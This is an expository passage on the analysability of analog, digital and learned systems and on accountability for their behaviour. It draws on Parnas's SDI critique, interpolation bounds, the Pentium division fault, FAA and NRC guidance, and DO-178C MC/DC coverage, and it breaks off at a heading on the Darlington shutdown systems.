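# Analysability of complex systems: checking analog, digital and learned components, and answering for what they do

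## The argument that nobody can answer for a system that cannot be analysed

Analysability is the degree to which a system's designers can establish, from its structure or by complete checking, what it will do in every permitted condition. A radio amplifier is highly analysable, a large computer program much less so, and a neural network, the kind of program behind present-day chatbots, arguably even less. Engineers have long treated analysability as a condition of trust, holding that a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict should not be used where its failures would kill people. A stronger claim is that when a system is so complex that nobody has grounds for saying what it will do, nobody can properly answer for what it does.

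Much of the reasoning goes back to the computer scientist David Parnas's resignation from a missile-defence advisory panel. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software to detect an attack, calculate trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, aim weapons and judge whether they had hit. The programme's office recruited Parnas, who was at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, to a panel on battle-management computing that paid $1,000 a day. (The panel had nine members according to Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, and ten according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.) Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985. With his letter he sent eight short essays, which he published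 that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

He had helped write the flight software for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber and did not object to weapons work in general. He objected that nobody would ever have good reason to believe the missile-defence software worked. Commander James Offutt of the defence office told Mohr that current programming techniques probably would not be reliable, but that the research was meant to find better ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Another panel member, Charles Seitz of Caltech, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced the system was either feasible or infeasible.

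### Analog, discrete-state and hybrid systems

In "Why software is unreliable", Parnas tried to explain why even the best programmers deliver products with faults that buyers would not tolerate in other engineering products. His explanation depends on the idea of a system's state, which is everything the system holds at one moment that affects what it does next. A lift's state includes the floor it is on, the position of its doors and the calls it has yet to serve. Depending on that state, pressing the button marked 3 may send the lift up, send it down or do nothing.

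Parnas defines an analog system as one made of components that have infinitely many stable states within a broad operating range and whose behaviour can be adequately described by continuous functions. Wordyard (2007), a blog, gives the everyday example of a radio's volume knob, where a listener who knows how loud the radio is at two settings can infer what happens between them. Parnas makes the stronger claim that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", because a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output.

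That claim holds only if the engineer designs the system carefully so that every component stays within its normal operating range. Mathematical analysis then covers the behaviour inside that range, and testing confirms that the components are inside it. Together, analysis and testing make the system reliable. An amplifier driven past its limits can distort badly, and the equations for its normal range do not predict how.

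A discrete-state or digital system has components with a finite number of stable states, and its designers make sure that what happens between those states does not matter. Engineers can no longer infer how the system will behave from neighbouring cases. Someone who knows what a combination lock does at 4-1-7, for example, cannot tell from that what it does at 4-1-8. Before computers, though, such systems were small enough to test exhaustively. Engineers made up for the missing mathematics by trying every combination of inputs and internal states, and every relevant sequence of them.

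Hybrid systems mix the two. Parnas's example is a circuit containing diodes, components that pass current in one direction and block it in the other. The engineer lists the few operating states the diodes can be in and applies continuous mathematics within each.

Computer hardware mostly works despite having a vast number of states, so it might look like a counterexample. Parnas attributed this reliability to repetition, because a computer consists of many copies of very small digital subsystems that engineers can analyse and test exhaustively. Design errors in hardware are exceptional and usually occur in the parts that do not repeat.

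### Why software differs

Software is a discrete-state system, but it lacks the repetition found in computer hardware. Programmers seldom have a good reason to write the same thing many times, so there is no small unit whose correctness carries over to the rest. According to Parnas, software has orders of magnitude more states than the non-repetitive parts of a computer, so it cannot be tested exhaustively like a combination lock. The mathematics used for an amplifier does not work either, because the functions that describe a program's behaviour are not continuous. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

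Parnas considered two ways of easing the problem. Programmers can divide software into modules, each with few enough cases to analyse completely. This helps, but a real system has many modules, and surprises come from conditions that arise when they interact. Programmers can also prove things about a program using mathematical logic, which can handle discontinuous functions. In 1985 the resulting expressions were often harder to understand than the program itself, and the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed tidy mathematical tasks.

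Proof also raises a difficulty unrelated to size, because a programmer can prove only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, such as "The doors never open unless the car is level with a floor" for a lift. Showing that a system meets its specification is called verification, and a lift inspector does a limited form of it by sending the car to each floor and watching the doors. Validation means showing that the specified system is the one its users need. A hospital's lift may meet every line of its specification and still be too small for a bed. Parnas made the same point about missile defence when he argued that nobody knew enough about enemy weapons and decoys to write a specification that anyone could trust, so he did not know what a proof of correctness would mean even if he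 had one.

Yet people rely on unproved software every day. Parnas explained that programming is a craft of trial and error. Companies release a program when they are finding new errors at a rate low enough for management to accept, and users discover many of the rest. Military software is developed the same way. Even a minor change to aircraft software required extensive ground tests and then flight tests close to battle conditions, and programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to make repairs.

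Missile-defence software would have no such history of use and repair. Its first realistic trial would be a nuclear attack, which might last half an hour and leave no time to correct anything. Parnas's *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) rests on the point that actual use could not verify the software's correctness. He thought that software like the A-7's, which was also too complex to test exhaustively, could earn some confidence through use and repair, so he did not regard complexity alone as making a system untrustworthy.

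### The argument in four steps

Stated generally, and extended from trust to responsibility, the argument runs as follows.

1. To answer for a system, a person needs grounds, before the system goes into use, for saying what it will do.
2. Such grounds come only from complete checking, from analysis of the system's structure, or from enough operating evidence.
3. Some systems allow none of these.
4. So nobody can answer for the results of those systems.

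Parnas supplied most of the material for steps 2 and 3 but did not draw the conclusion in step 4, because his verdict concerned what engineers could believe about the software and not who would be to blame for it. *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter from ten computer scientists including Ardis and Basili, explicitly links responsibility to grounds for belief. It defended research on proving programs correct against a philosopher's attack. The ten wrote that the purpose of this research was to build systems whose developers would be willing to "stand before the public and take responsibility" for the consequences of deploying them. They conceded that the field had not yet reached that goal.

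The argument depends on how strong the grounds must be. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. That is much less than certainty. If step 1 requires certainty, hardly any bridge or aircraft passes, so the argument rules out far too much. If it requires only sufficient confidence, step 1 is plausible but step 3 is harder to establish, because partial evidence might be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set a high standard in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The classical approach they describe requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and they report that its practitioners consider this infeasible for artificial intelligence and machine learning.

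"Answer for" needs the same care. A person or organisation is accountable for an outcome when others can hold them to it. Accountability has two parts: answerability, the duty and ability to give reasons for the outcome to those entitled to ask, and liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. If a lift's doors open onto an empty shaft and a tenant falls, the building's owner owes the tenant and the safety inspector an explanation, and may also owe money. An owner who has no idea why the doors opened can still pay. Philosophers and lawyers dispute how much understanding each duty requires, but the argument clearly needs to use one meaning throughout. Someone who accepts step 1 because giving reasons takes understanding cannot then take step 4 to mean that nobody owes compensation.

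Steps 2 and 3 can also be challenged. The list of sources in step 2 may be too narrow, or it may apply to the wrong object. Engineers who cannot predict a component might still predict the machine around it, if a simpler part reliably overrides the component whenever it is about to do harm. Step 3 depends on the methods available at the time. Parnas did not expect twenty years of research to enable him to build the missile-defence software, but a forecast about one project does not show which systems will be impossible to analyse forty years later.

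Analysability and accountability have narrower meanings in software-quality standards. ISO/IEC (2023), the two international standards bodies, divide product quality into nine characteristics in their standard 25010, and analysability is part of the one called maintainability. *Maintainability*, a public summary of the model, describes analysability as how effectively and efficiently people can assess the impact of an intended change or diagnose a product's faults. A draft companion standard from ISO/IEC (2026) measures it with ratios, such as the number of operations that the product logs divided by the number that need an audit trail. The draft treats accountability in a similar way, as a product's capability to let people trace each action to the one entity that performed it. A program that logged every operation under the right user's name could score perfectly on both measures even if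 its designers could not predict what it would do.

### Neural networks and the sources of opacity

Parnas devoted one of the eight essays to a scathing critique of artificial intelligence. He was writing about rule-based programming, in which developers ask human experts for their rules of thumb, encode them, and add another rule whenever they find a case that the old ones do not handle. A person had written every rule in these programs, but Parnas said that their behaviour was usually poorly understood and hard to predict, and that he trusted them even less than ordinary unstructured code.

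Nobody writes the rules of a neural network. The network is a large mathematical function built from units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the answer on. Training sets the weights. The developers typically start with random values, feed in an example, and use a formula called the loss to measure how far the output is from the desired one. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the training program shifts every weight slightly that way, replacing each weight *w* with *w* − *η*·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* a small step size. After a very large number of such steps the network may perform well, and the developers hold a list of weights, often billions of them, none of which they chose. A part whose behaviour comes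 from training is called a learned component. Most networks compute something close to a continuous function, which on Parnas's scheme should make them easier to check, but continuity by itself sets no useful limit on how sharply the output can change.

The usual complaint about such components is that they are opaque, meaning that their designers cannot tell from the internal workings why they do what they do. If a spam filter puts a letter from the bank in the junk folder, its developers can read every weight involved and still be unable to give the reason. People also use "opacity" more loosely, for any case in which someone cannot see how a decision came about. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of the people looking, and the characteristics of machine-learning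 algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Disclosure would remove the secrecy, and training or a hired expert would fix the illiteracy. The four-step argument concerns the third source, which leaves even designers with full access and training unable to explain why the system does what it does.

In practice the sources are easy to confuse, and the confusion sometimes benefits somebody. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, makes this case in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026). His example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. The company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. For years the company fought to limit what it had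 to disclose, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed.

Cofone argues more generally that a system can be hard to explain fully and still be open to scrutiny. The reversal figure is operating evidence that anyone could have collected without understanding the model, although it does not give the error rate for all denials, since the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases. An organisation that holds such figures, or could easily have gathered them, cannot credibly claim that its system allows no grounds at all.

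## How analog circuits and small digital devices are checked completely

Operating figures show how a system has behaved so far. For some devices, engineers can also establish what will happen in conditions that nobody has tried. They take a limited number of measurements of an analog circuit and use mathematics to work out the rest. A small digital device has a finite number of cases, so they can test every one or show that a short list of checks covers them all. Both methods depend on some prior knowledge of the device's structure and can fail when that knowledge is wrong.

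### Covering the gaps between measurements

Suppose that an amplifier's output changes by at most *L* volts for each volt of change in its input. An engineer measures the output at inputs spaced a distance *d* apart. Any other input *x* then lies no further than *d*/2 from the nearest measured input *x*₀, so

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ *L*·|*x* − *x*₀| ≤ *L*·*d*/2.

The output at any unmeasured input therefore differs from the reading at the nearest measured input by at most *L*·*d*/2. For an amplifier that accepts 0 to 5 V and whose slope never exceeds *L* = 2, measuring every *d* = 0.05 V, including both ends, takes 101 readings. The largest possible error is then 2 × 0.025 = 0.05 V.

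An engineer can often estimate the output more accurately by using the readings on both sides of the gap and taking the midpoint of the range of possible outputs. If the two readings differ by Δ, this estimate is wrong by at most (*L*·*d* − |Δ|)/2. When they differ by 0.09 V, the maximum error is 0.005 V, because an output that must change at nearly its maximum rate to get from one reading to the other can't stray far from a straight line between them.

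The number of measurements grows quickly with extra inputs. With three inputs of 0 to 5 V at the same spacing, the grid has 101³ = 1,030,301 points, which takes about twelve days at one measurement a second. The guarantee also gets weaker, because if the output has a slope of at most 2 in each input, the three errors can add up to 0.15 V.

The engineer cannot get *L*, the limit on the output's slope, from the measurements. An output could match all 101 readings and still have a steep enough 3 V spike between two of them. To rule that out, the engineer has to show from the circuit's design that such a slope is impossible. Parnas described this division of labour between analysis and testing.

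### Linear circuits, feedback and tolerances

Many analog circuits are approximately linear, so engineers can skip most of those million measurements. In a linear circuit, the response to several inputs is the sum of the responses to each one alone, a property called superposition. A mixer with three inputs follows the equation *output* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃, so an engineer who has measured the three gains (*a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃) can calculate the output for any combination of input voltages. If the gains are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, inputs of 2 V, 1 V and 1 V give 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 V.

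Superposition also applies to signals that change over time. Practically any signal can be written as a sum of sine waves, and a linear circuit with fixed components only scales and delays each wave. An engineer can therefore feed in sine waves across the relevant range of frequencies, record the gain and delay at each, and use these to calculate the response to speech, music or a sudden jump in voltage.

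Amplifiers with feedback must also be checked for oscillation. Many amplifiers send part of their output back and subtract it from the input, which makes their gain steadier. But the signal takes time to go round the loop. At a frequency where the delay is half a cycle, or 180 degrees, subtracting the returned signal has the same effect as adding it. If the signal also comes back at full strength, the circuit oscillates with no input.

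Engineers use two measures of how far a design is from that point. Gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could grow before reaching 1 at the frequency where the delay is 180 degrees. If the signal returns at a quarter of its strength at that frequency, the gain margin is 4. Phase margin is how much the delay could grow before reaching 180 degrees at the frequency where the gain is exactly 1. If the delay at that frequency is 120 degrees, the phase margin is 60 degrees.

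The analysis so far describes the circuit as drawn, but manufactured components differ slightly from their labelled values. Worst-case tolerance analysis calculates what happens when they all differ in the most harmful direction. In a common amplifier design, two resistors set the gain to 1 + *R*₂/*R*₁, so equal resistors give a gain of 2. If each resistor may be 1% off, the gain can reach 1 + 1.01/0.99 ≈ 2.02. Some of the amplifiers produced would then exceed the slope limit of 2 in the earlier example, and the error bound would rise from 0.05 V to about 0.0505 V.

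A circuit with 20 components has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of highest and lowest component values. The engineer seldom needs to try them all. If raising a component's value always moves the output in the same direction, the engineer can use calculus to find that direction for each component, then find the highest and lowest outputs with two calculations. If the direction changes partway, as it can in a filter tuned to one frequency, the worst case may lie between the extreme values, where these two calculations would miss it.

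Components also change with age. The US National Academies noted that analog electronics drift and digital electronics essentially do not, so digital equipment keeps its calibration better. A complete check of an analog circuit therefore has to allow for ageing or be repeated.

### Hidden surprises in continuous systems

Parnas's claim that continuous systems hold no hidden surprises does not cover components driven past their operating range, as happens in saturation. If the amplifier's output cannot go above 9 V, it is twice the input until the input reaches 4.5 V, and then stays at 9 V. Superposition fails because inputs of 2 V and 3 V give 4 V and 6 V separately but 9 V together, instead of 10 V. The interpolation bound still holds, because the flat part has a slope of 0, which is less than 2.

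Oscillation is harder to deal with because the bound assumes that the present input fixes the output, whereas an oscillating amplifier's output changes even when its input is constant. A long cable on the output can add enough delay to use up the phase margin and cause oscillation, which slow, steady measurements may miss if it is fast enough. Checking steady voltages works well for a circuit of switches and relays, where a given point should be at, say, 28 V ± 10%. But *The Assessment of LOGMOD* (2017), an evaluation of a troubleshooting method, points out that such static checks are only a small part of the functional testing for many digital circuits and for servomechanisms, which use feedback to control motion.

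Chaotic circuits contradict the claim. The engineer Leon Chua devised one in 1983 from two capacitors, an inductor, a resistor and a single nonlinear component. Continuous equations describe it, yet tiny differences in its starting voltages grow exponentially. If such a difference doubles every millisecond, *L* is about a million after 20 milliseconds. With starting voltages tested 0.05 V apart, the interpolation bound then allows an error of some 26,000 V. The bound is still true but useless, because the circuit's voltages never exceed a few volts. Continuity guarantees that a small enough change has a small effect, but that change may be smaller than an engineer can achieve.

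The equations may also describe the wrong circuit. Current sometimes takes a path the designer never intended, known as a sneak path. In November 1960 NASA's unmanned Mercury-Redstone 1 rocket rose about 10 cm and settled back on its launch pad. Every part worked properly, but a cable that grounded the rocket electrically had come away about 29 milliseconds before another cable, and in that interval current took a sneak path through the relay that shut down the engine. Users of LOGMOD, which charts how the readings in a piece of equipment depend on one another, also found sneak paths in finished designs, according to *The Assessment of LOGMOD*.

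Designers of analog circuits on chips therefore rely heavily on simulation. They solve the circuit's equations numerically at the extremes of temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation, then run many more simulations with component values drawn at random. This finds many faults, but it covers only the inputs and time spans they chose to simulate. Researchers can calculate bounds on everything a small circuit, such as a simple oscillator, might do, but the work grows rapidly with the number of voltages and currents to follow. Parnas's claim holds for a circuit that has a known and modest *L*, adequate stability margins and no unintended connections, all of which the engineer has to establish.

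### Counting the cases of a digital device

Engineers can check a digital device without interpolation if they can try every case. A controller with 8 on-off inputs and 4 internal states has 2⁸ × 4 = 1,024 combinations of input and state. A device that compares two 16-bit numbers and keeps nothing in memory has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, input combinations, which take 72 minutes to test at a million tests a second. Two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, combinations, and a million machines each running a billion tests a second would need roughly ten million billion years to try them all.

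These counts assume that the tester can put the device into any state and see which state it moves to. If so, 1,024 tests check the small controller completely, because any sequence of inputs, however long, is a chain of single steps that the tester has already checked. This is why chip designers often build in extra wiring that lets test equipment load and read the internal memory.

Without such access the tester can only reset the controller, feed it a sequence of inputs and watch the outputs. A result the mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 implies that if the controller has no more than four states, any difference between it and its four-state specification will show up in some sequence of seven steps. But with 256 possible inputs at each step, there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, such sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 2,000 years.

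Better-chosen sequences greatly reduce this. A method that Tsun Chow published in 1978 steers the device through every transition in the specification, then applies a few more inputs to identify the state it has reached. For the four-state controller, that takes about 3,000 short sequences. The method works only if the tester knows the maximum number of states, which depends on someone having examined the device's internals. Each extra state the device might have multiplies the work by about 256. A lift controller with a forgotten counter that jams the doors on the thousandth trip would pass every test of fewer than a thousand trips.

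A circuit's structure can also greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. The simplest circuit for adding two numbers is a row of identical cells, one for each binary digit. Each cell has three on-off inputs, so it has eight possible input combinations. Engineers can design eight test patterns that together put every cell through all eight combinations. If the cells are connected as designed and any fault lies within a single cell, these eight patterns check a 64-bit adder completely. Without those assumptions, a complete check would take 3.4 × 10³⁸ tests. Parnas credited this kind of repetition for the reliability of computer hardware.

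### The Pentium fault and proofs of arithmetic

Division circuits are less regular than adders, and in 1994 the one in Intel's new Pentium processor was found to be faulty. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, discovered the fault while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. When dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the Pentium gave 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

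The Pentium used a form of long division, producing one digit of the answer at a time, but in base 4 and with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it looked up the next digit *q* in a table, using the leading bits of the divisor *D* and of the current remainder *p*. The new remainder was 4*p* − *qD*. The method works as long as the remainder stays between −⅔*D* and ⅔*D*. Five of the table's 1,066 entries contained 0 instead of 2. Where the correct digit has to be 2, 4*p* is more than four-thirds of *D*, so using 0 leaves a remainder too large for the later digits to correct.

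Intel estimated that a random division had about one chance in nine billion of going wrong. At that rate, a billion random tests would have had only about a one in ten chance of revealing the fault, and simulating a chip before manufacture is far slower than running it. A much better check is to use the rule about the remainder. An engineer proves that if the remainder is within its limits before a step, every table entry the circuit can look up keeps it within them afterwards. The limits then hold at every step of every division. This proof requires checking only about a thousand table entries, whereas there are far too many pairs of operands to test, and the five bad entries fail the check immediately.

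Chip makers adopted this kind of reasoning soon afterwards. AMD had the division routine of its K5 processor proved correct with ACL2, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that proof had largely replaced testing for checking the design of the part of the Core i7 processor that does arithmetic. They relied mainly on symbolic simulation, in which engineers use variables instead of particular numbers as the circuit's inputs, derive a logical formula for each output bit and compare it with the required formula. A match shows that the design gives the required output for every operand, but an individual chip may still have a manufacturing defect.

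Complete checks of this kind cover only parts of a modern chip. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14% of custom-chip projects produced a first chip that worked well enough to avoid another manufacturing round, down from 24% two years earlier. The failures include analog, timing and power problems as well as logical mistakes, and companies fix most of them before selling the chip. Still, the result suggests that design errors in hardware are not rare, unless one counts only the errors that reach customers.

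### The line between simple and complex devices in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (AC 20-152A, 2022) classifies custom chips and programmable logic devices (chips whose circuits a customer configures after manufacture) as simple or complex. A device is simple only if tests and analyses together can ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior", and otherwise it is complex.

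That is close to a legal definition of analysability, although the circular is not law and a manufacturer may propose another way of complying. The definition does not depend on how much harm a failure would do, so a small interlock may be simple even if its failure could be catastrophic, and an entertainment system may be very complex even if its failure would do little harm. The FAA grades harm separately with development assurance levels, which run down from A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The circular applies to levels A, B and C.

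The FAA lists features that the applicant should weigh, including the number and simplicity of the functions and interfaces, the number of states and transitions between them, and whether the blocks of the design are independent. It sets no numerical limit. The applicant also counts the independent clocks, the signals that keep a circuit's parts in step, because two parts running on different clocks may exchange a signal while it is changing.

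The FAA warns that an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex. This is because the numbers of possible states multiply when the items interact. Ten controllers with four states each have 40 states in total if each works alone, but if they influence one another, the tester has to consider 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states. Parnas made the same objection to relying on small software modules.

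For a simple device, the applicant defines the functions, verifies them completely through tests and analyses, controls changes to the design, and confirms that the manufactured device matches it. This takes much less paperwork than for a complex device. The applicant must still check the circuit's timing across variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacture. A digital device is made of analog parts, so counting its states is valid only if every signal settles before the next step begins.

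A complex device has to satisfy DO-254, an April 2000 standard from the aviation body RTCA, and several further objectives. The applicant validates every requirement, and at levels A and B has someone independent do so. At those two levels the applicant also traces the detailed design back to the requirements and specifies how the device should behave in abnormal and boundary conditions. Engineers review the tests and the design tools' reports, and may measure how much of the design the tests have exercised, which is called coverage.

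The FAA states explicitly that such coverage does not show whether the testing was complete. For complex devices, it accepts evidence that competent people followed a careful process and checked one another's work. Step 2 of the four-step argument omits this kind of evidence. Process evidence is weaker than any complete check because careful people can share a mistaken assumption. Its value also depends on a record of similar processes producing good devices.

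### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants install several copies of the same equipment to protect against random breakdowns. In an example plant described by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four redundant analog channels monitor the reactor and send signals to two redundant trains of digital logic, either of which can shut it down. If each of four copies fails once in a thousand demands, for unrelated reasons, all four will fail together once in a trillion demands. But copies that share a design fault can all fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If some unusual condition triggers that fault once in ten thousand demands, all four will fail together about that often.

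The figures in that example are invented, and nobody has good real figures for digital systems. The NRC staff's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position* says that experience so far is insufficient to give confidence in any estimate of how often digital common-cause failures occur. An applicant who wants to dismiss the possibility of such failures therefore needs a better basis than a low estimated frequency.

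Complete testing is one way to dismiss it. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for the agency's own reviewers now in its ninth revision, sets out what the tests have to cover:

- every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of them, except for unused inputs that the system can force into a defined safe state;
- for analog inputs, every combination over the entire operating range, including defined values above and below it;
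- every logic path that the system can execute;
- every transition between functional states, in all modes of operation.

The tester must compare all the outputs with expected results written beforehand, on a system that accurately represents the one to be installed. The results must also account for spurious operation, in which equipment starts when it isn't needed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, asked whether an applicant had to meet every item in such lists. The NRC staff answered that reviewers should assume so unless the text says otherwise.

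Few systems can pass, and the NRC itself holds that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, digital control systems cannot be fully tested and their failure mechanisms cannot be completely known. So the agency that licenses these systems accepts much of step 3 of the argument. Taken literally, a requirement to test every sequence of inputs would exclude even a device with one button, because the button can be pressed any number of times. An applicant can meet the requirement only by showing that the device has a limited number of states and that the tests cover every transition between them, as with the four-state controller.

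Nuclear Automation Engineering, a consultancy, raised a similar objection to the requirement for analog inputs during work on the previous revision. It pointed out that an analog input has infinitely many test points over its operating range, and that infinitely many upward and downward changes are possible from any steady condition. The firm thought a finite number of tests could support a qualitative judgement about less important equipment, but not the strict assessment required for the most important safety systems.

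The NRC has not answered this in its published replies. Scarola, the firm's engineer, sent the comments on 26 May 2020 for a meeting of the agency's advisory committee, ten weeks after the closing date that the NRC (2021) gives for formal comments. The NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* covers earlier letters from the firm but not this point. The NRC counted 35 comments on the next revision, all from the Nuclear Energy Institute, and it still asks for every combination over the whole analog range in the 2024 text.

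The agency could have given a partial answer. A digital system converts each analog voltage into one of a limited number of steps before its logic uses it, so the logic handles a finite number of values. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 steps. This helps when a device has one or two such inputs, but four inputs have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which would take nine years to test at a million per second. Testing sequences of inputs would take even longer.

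The interpolation bound does not help the tester either, because protective logic is designed to switch its output abruptly. A circuit that shuts down the reactor when a reading passes 7.5 V gives opposite outputs at 7.49 V and 7.51 V, so no finite *L* applies across the threshold. An engineer can show from the design that the output changes nowhere else and then test closely around that point. This argument is sound, but it combines testing with analysis, and the applicant would have to present it as a combination of the two.

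### What regulators ask of systems that fail the test

A nuclear applicant can still get approval for a system that is too complicated to test completely. The most established alternative is diversity, which means performing the same safety function in different ways so that one design fault is unlikely to disable them all. In its replies on the previous revision, the NRC agreed that diversity and testability were then the only approved design features for ruling out a common-cause failure, but it did not exclude the possibility of others.

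Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that using different algorithms for diversity does not help if the fault lies in the digital platform that runs them all. The NRC now requires each diverse part to perform the safety function alone, without relying on common components or software open to the same failure. The parts also may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.

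Applicants can use other measures in place of diversity if they justify them. At the Nuclear Energy Institute's suggestion, the NRC added the example of a watchdog timer that works independently of the main software and puts the equipment into a safe state. For less important systems, a qualitative assessment based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience may be enough. The agency contrasts the reactor shutdown system with the control room chiller, whose failure gives operators time to respond.

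An applicant that cannot rule out a common-cause failure may show that the plant would stay within acceptable limits even if every copy failed, that the failure adds little risk, or that something else, such as an existing system or an operator working by hand, would do the job in time. The NRC requires a diverse backup when the failure is significant to risk and no other measure is adequate.

An analog backup is attractive because, as Nuclear Automation Engineering noted, analog technology cannot have a digital design defect. It can have other defects, such as sneak paths and inadequate stability margins, and the National Academies reported that suppliers were phasing out their stocks of analog spare parts. The NRC does not require analog equipment or even direct wiring, but it expects the main control room to have displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, such as stopping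 the nuclear reaction and cooling the core, that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system. An applicant may use another arrangement if it can show that the arrangement is as safe.

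## How software is checked by structure, review and proof

Even a small program has far too many states to test exhaustively. One that stores only ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, possible states, not counting its inputs. Engineers who need to trust software therefore divide it into parts small enough to study, trace each line of code to a requirement, measure how much of the code their tests have run and, for a few critical programs, prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

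### Modules, requirements and coverage

A module is a part of a program that the other parts can use only through a short list of operations. In a lift controller, one module might read the door sensor and provide a single operation that reports whether the door is closed. A reviewer checks the module against a description of that operation, and can then rely on the description when checking the rest of the program. If the owner fits a different sensor, programmers change only that module and the reviewer rechecks only that module. Parnas proposed dividing programs this way in 1972 and called it information hiding. The method fails when modules affect each other in ways their descriptions leave out, such as through a shared block of memory.

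Aviation developers also have to account for every line of code. Under their standard, DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011, they must write requirements, refine them into more detailed ones, write code from those, and record the links in both directions. They can use the links to find requirements with no code, which mean a function is missing, and code with no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

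Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide to the standard's previous edition, explains that someone who writes tests by reading the code tends to accept whatever the code does as correct, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmers forgot. After running the tests, the developers measure coverage to find code that the tests did not reach. They may then discover a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose.

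The required test coverage depends on the software's assurance level, which runs down from A, as it does for aircraft hardware. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false. At level A, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), as the testing company Rapita Systems notes.

None of these checks reveals a requirement that is itself wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran a wet runway after landing at Warsaw. In the simplified account in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009), the software blocked reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, unless the wheels were turning, because turning wheels were supposed to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned, so its wheels did not turn and reverse thrust stayed blocked. The software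 met its requirements exactly, so even perfect tracing would only have confirmed that the code matched the mistaken requirement.

### MC/DC on a decision with three conditions

Suppose a revised design allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are turning. This decision has three conditions, each true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations. MC/DC needs fewer tests. For each condition, it requires two tests that differ only in that condition and give opposite outcomes, which shows that the condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests are enough:

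| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on gear | Wheels turning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | yes | no | blocked |
| 3 | yes | no | no | blocked |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels.

With *n* conditions, this form of the rule needs at least *n* + 1 tests. The tests can be drawn as dots, with one line for each condition joining its pair of tests. Moving along a line changes only that line's condition, and no other line can change it back, so the lines cannot form a closed loop. Drawing *n* lines without a loop takes at least *n* + 1 dots. If each condition appears only once in the decision, *n* + 1 tests are enough.

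MC/DC greatly reduces the number of tests needed for decisions with many conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five aircraft units from 1995 contained about 20,000 logical expressions. About 81% had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC needs about 37 tests.

In exchange, some wrong logic can pass. A programmer might mistakenly write code that allows reverse thrust when exactly one of the two ground signals is present, instead of at least one. This code gives the right answer in all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC on it. But it would block reverse thrust on every ordinary landing, when the gear carries weight and the wheels turn. Of the 256 possible decisions on three conditions, 16 pass all four tests, and 15 of those are wrong. A tester working from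 the requirements would almost certainly try an ordinary landing and find the fault, so coverage is much more useful for judging such tests than for generating them. Jackson complained in 2009 that MC/DC was extremely costly and that studies had yet to confirm its benefits.

### The Darlington shutdown systems

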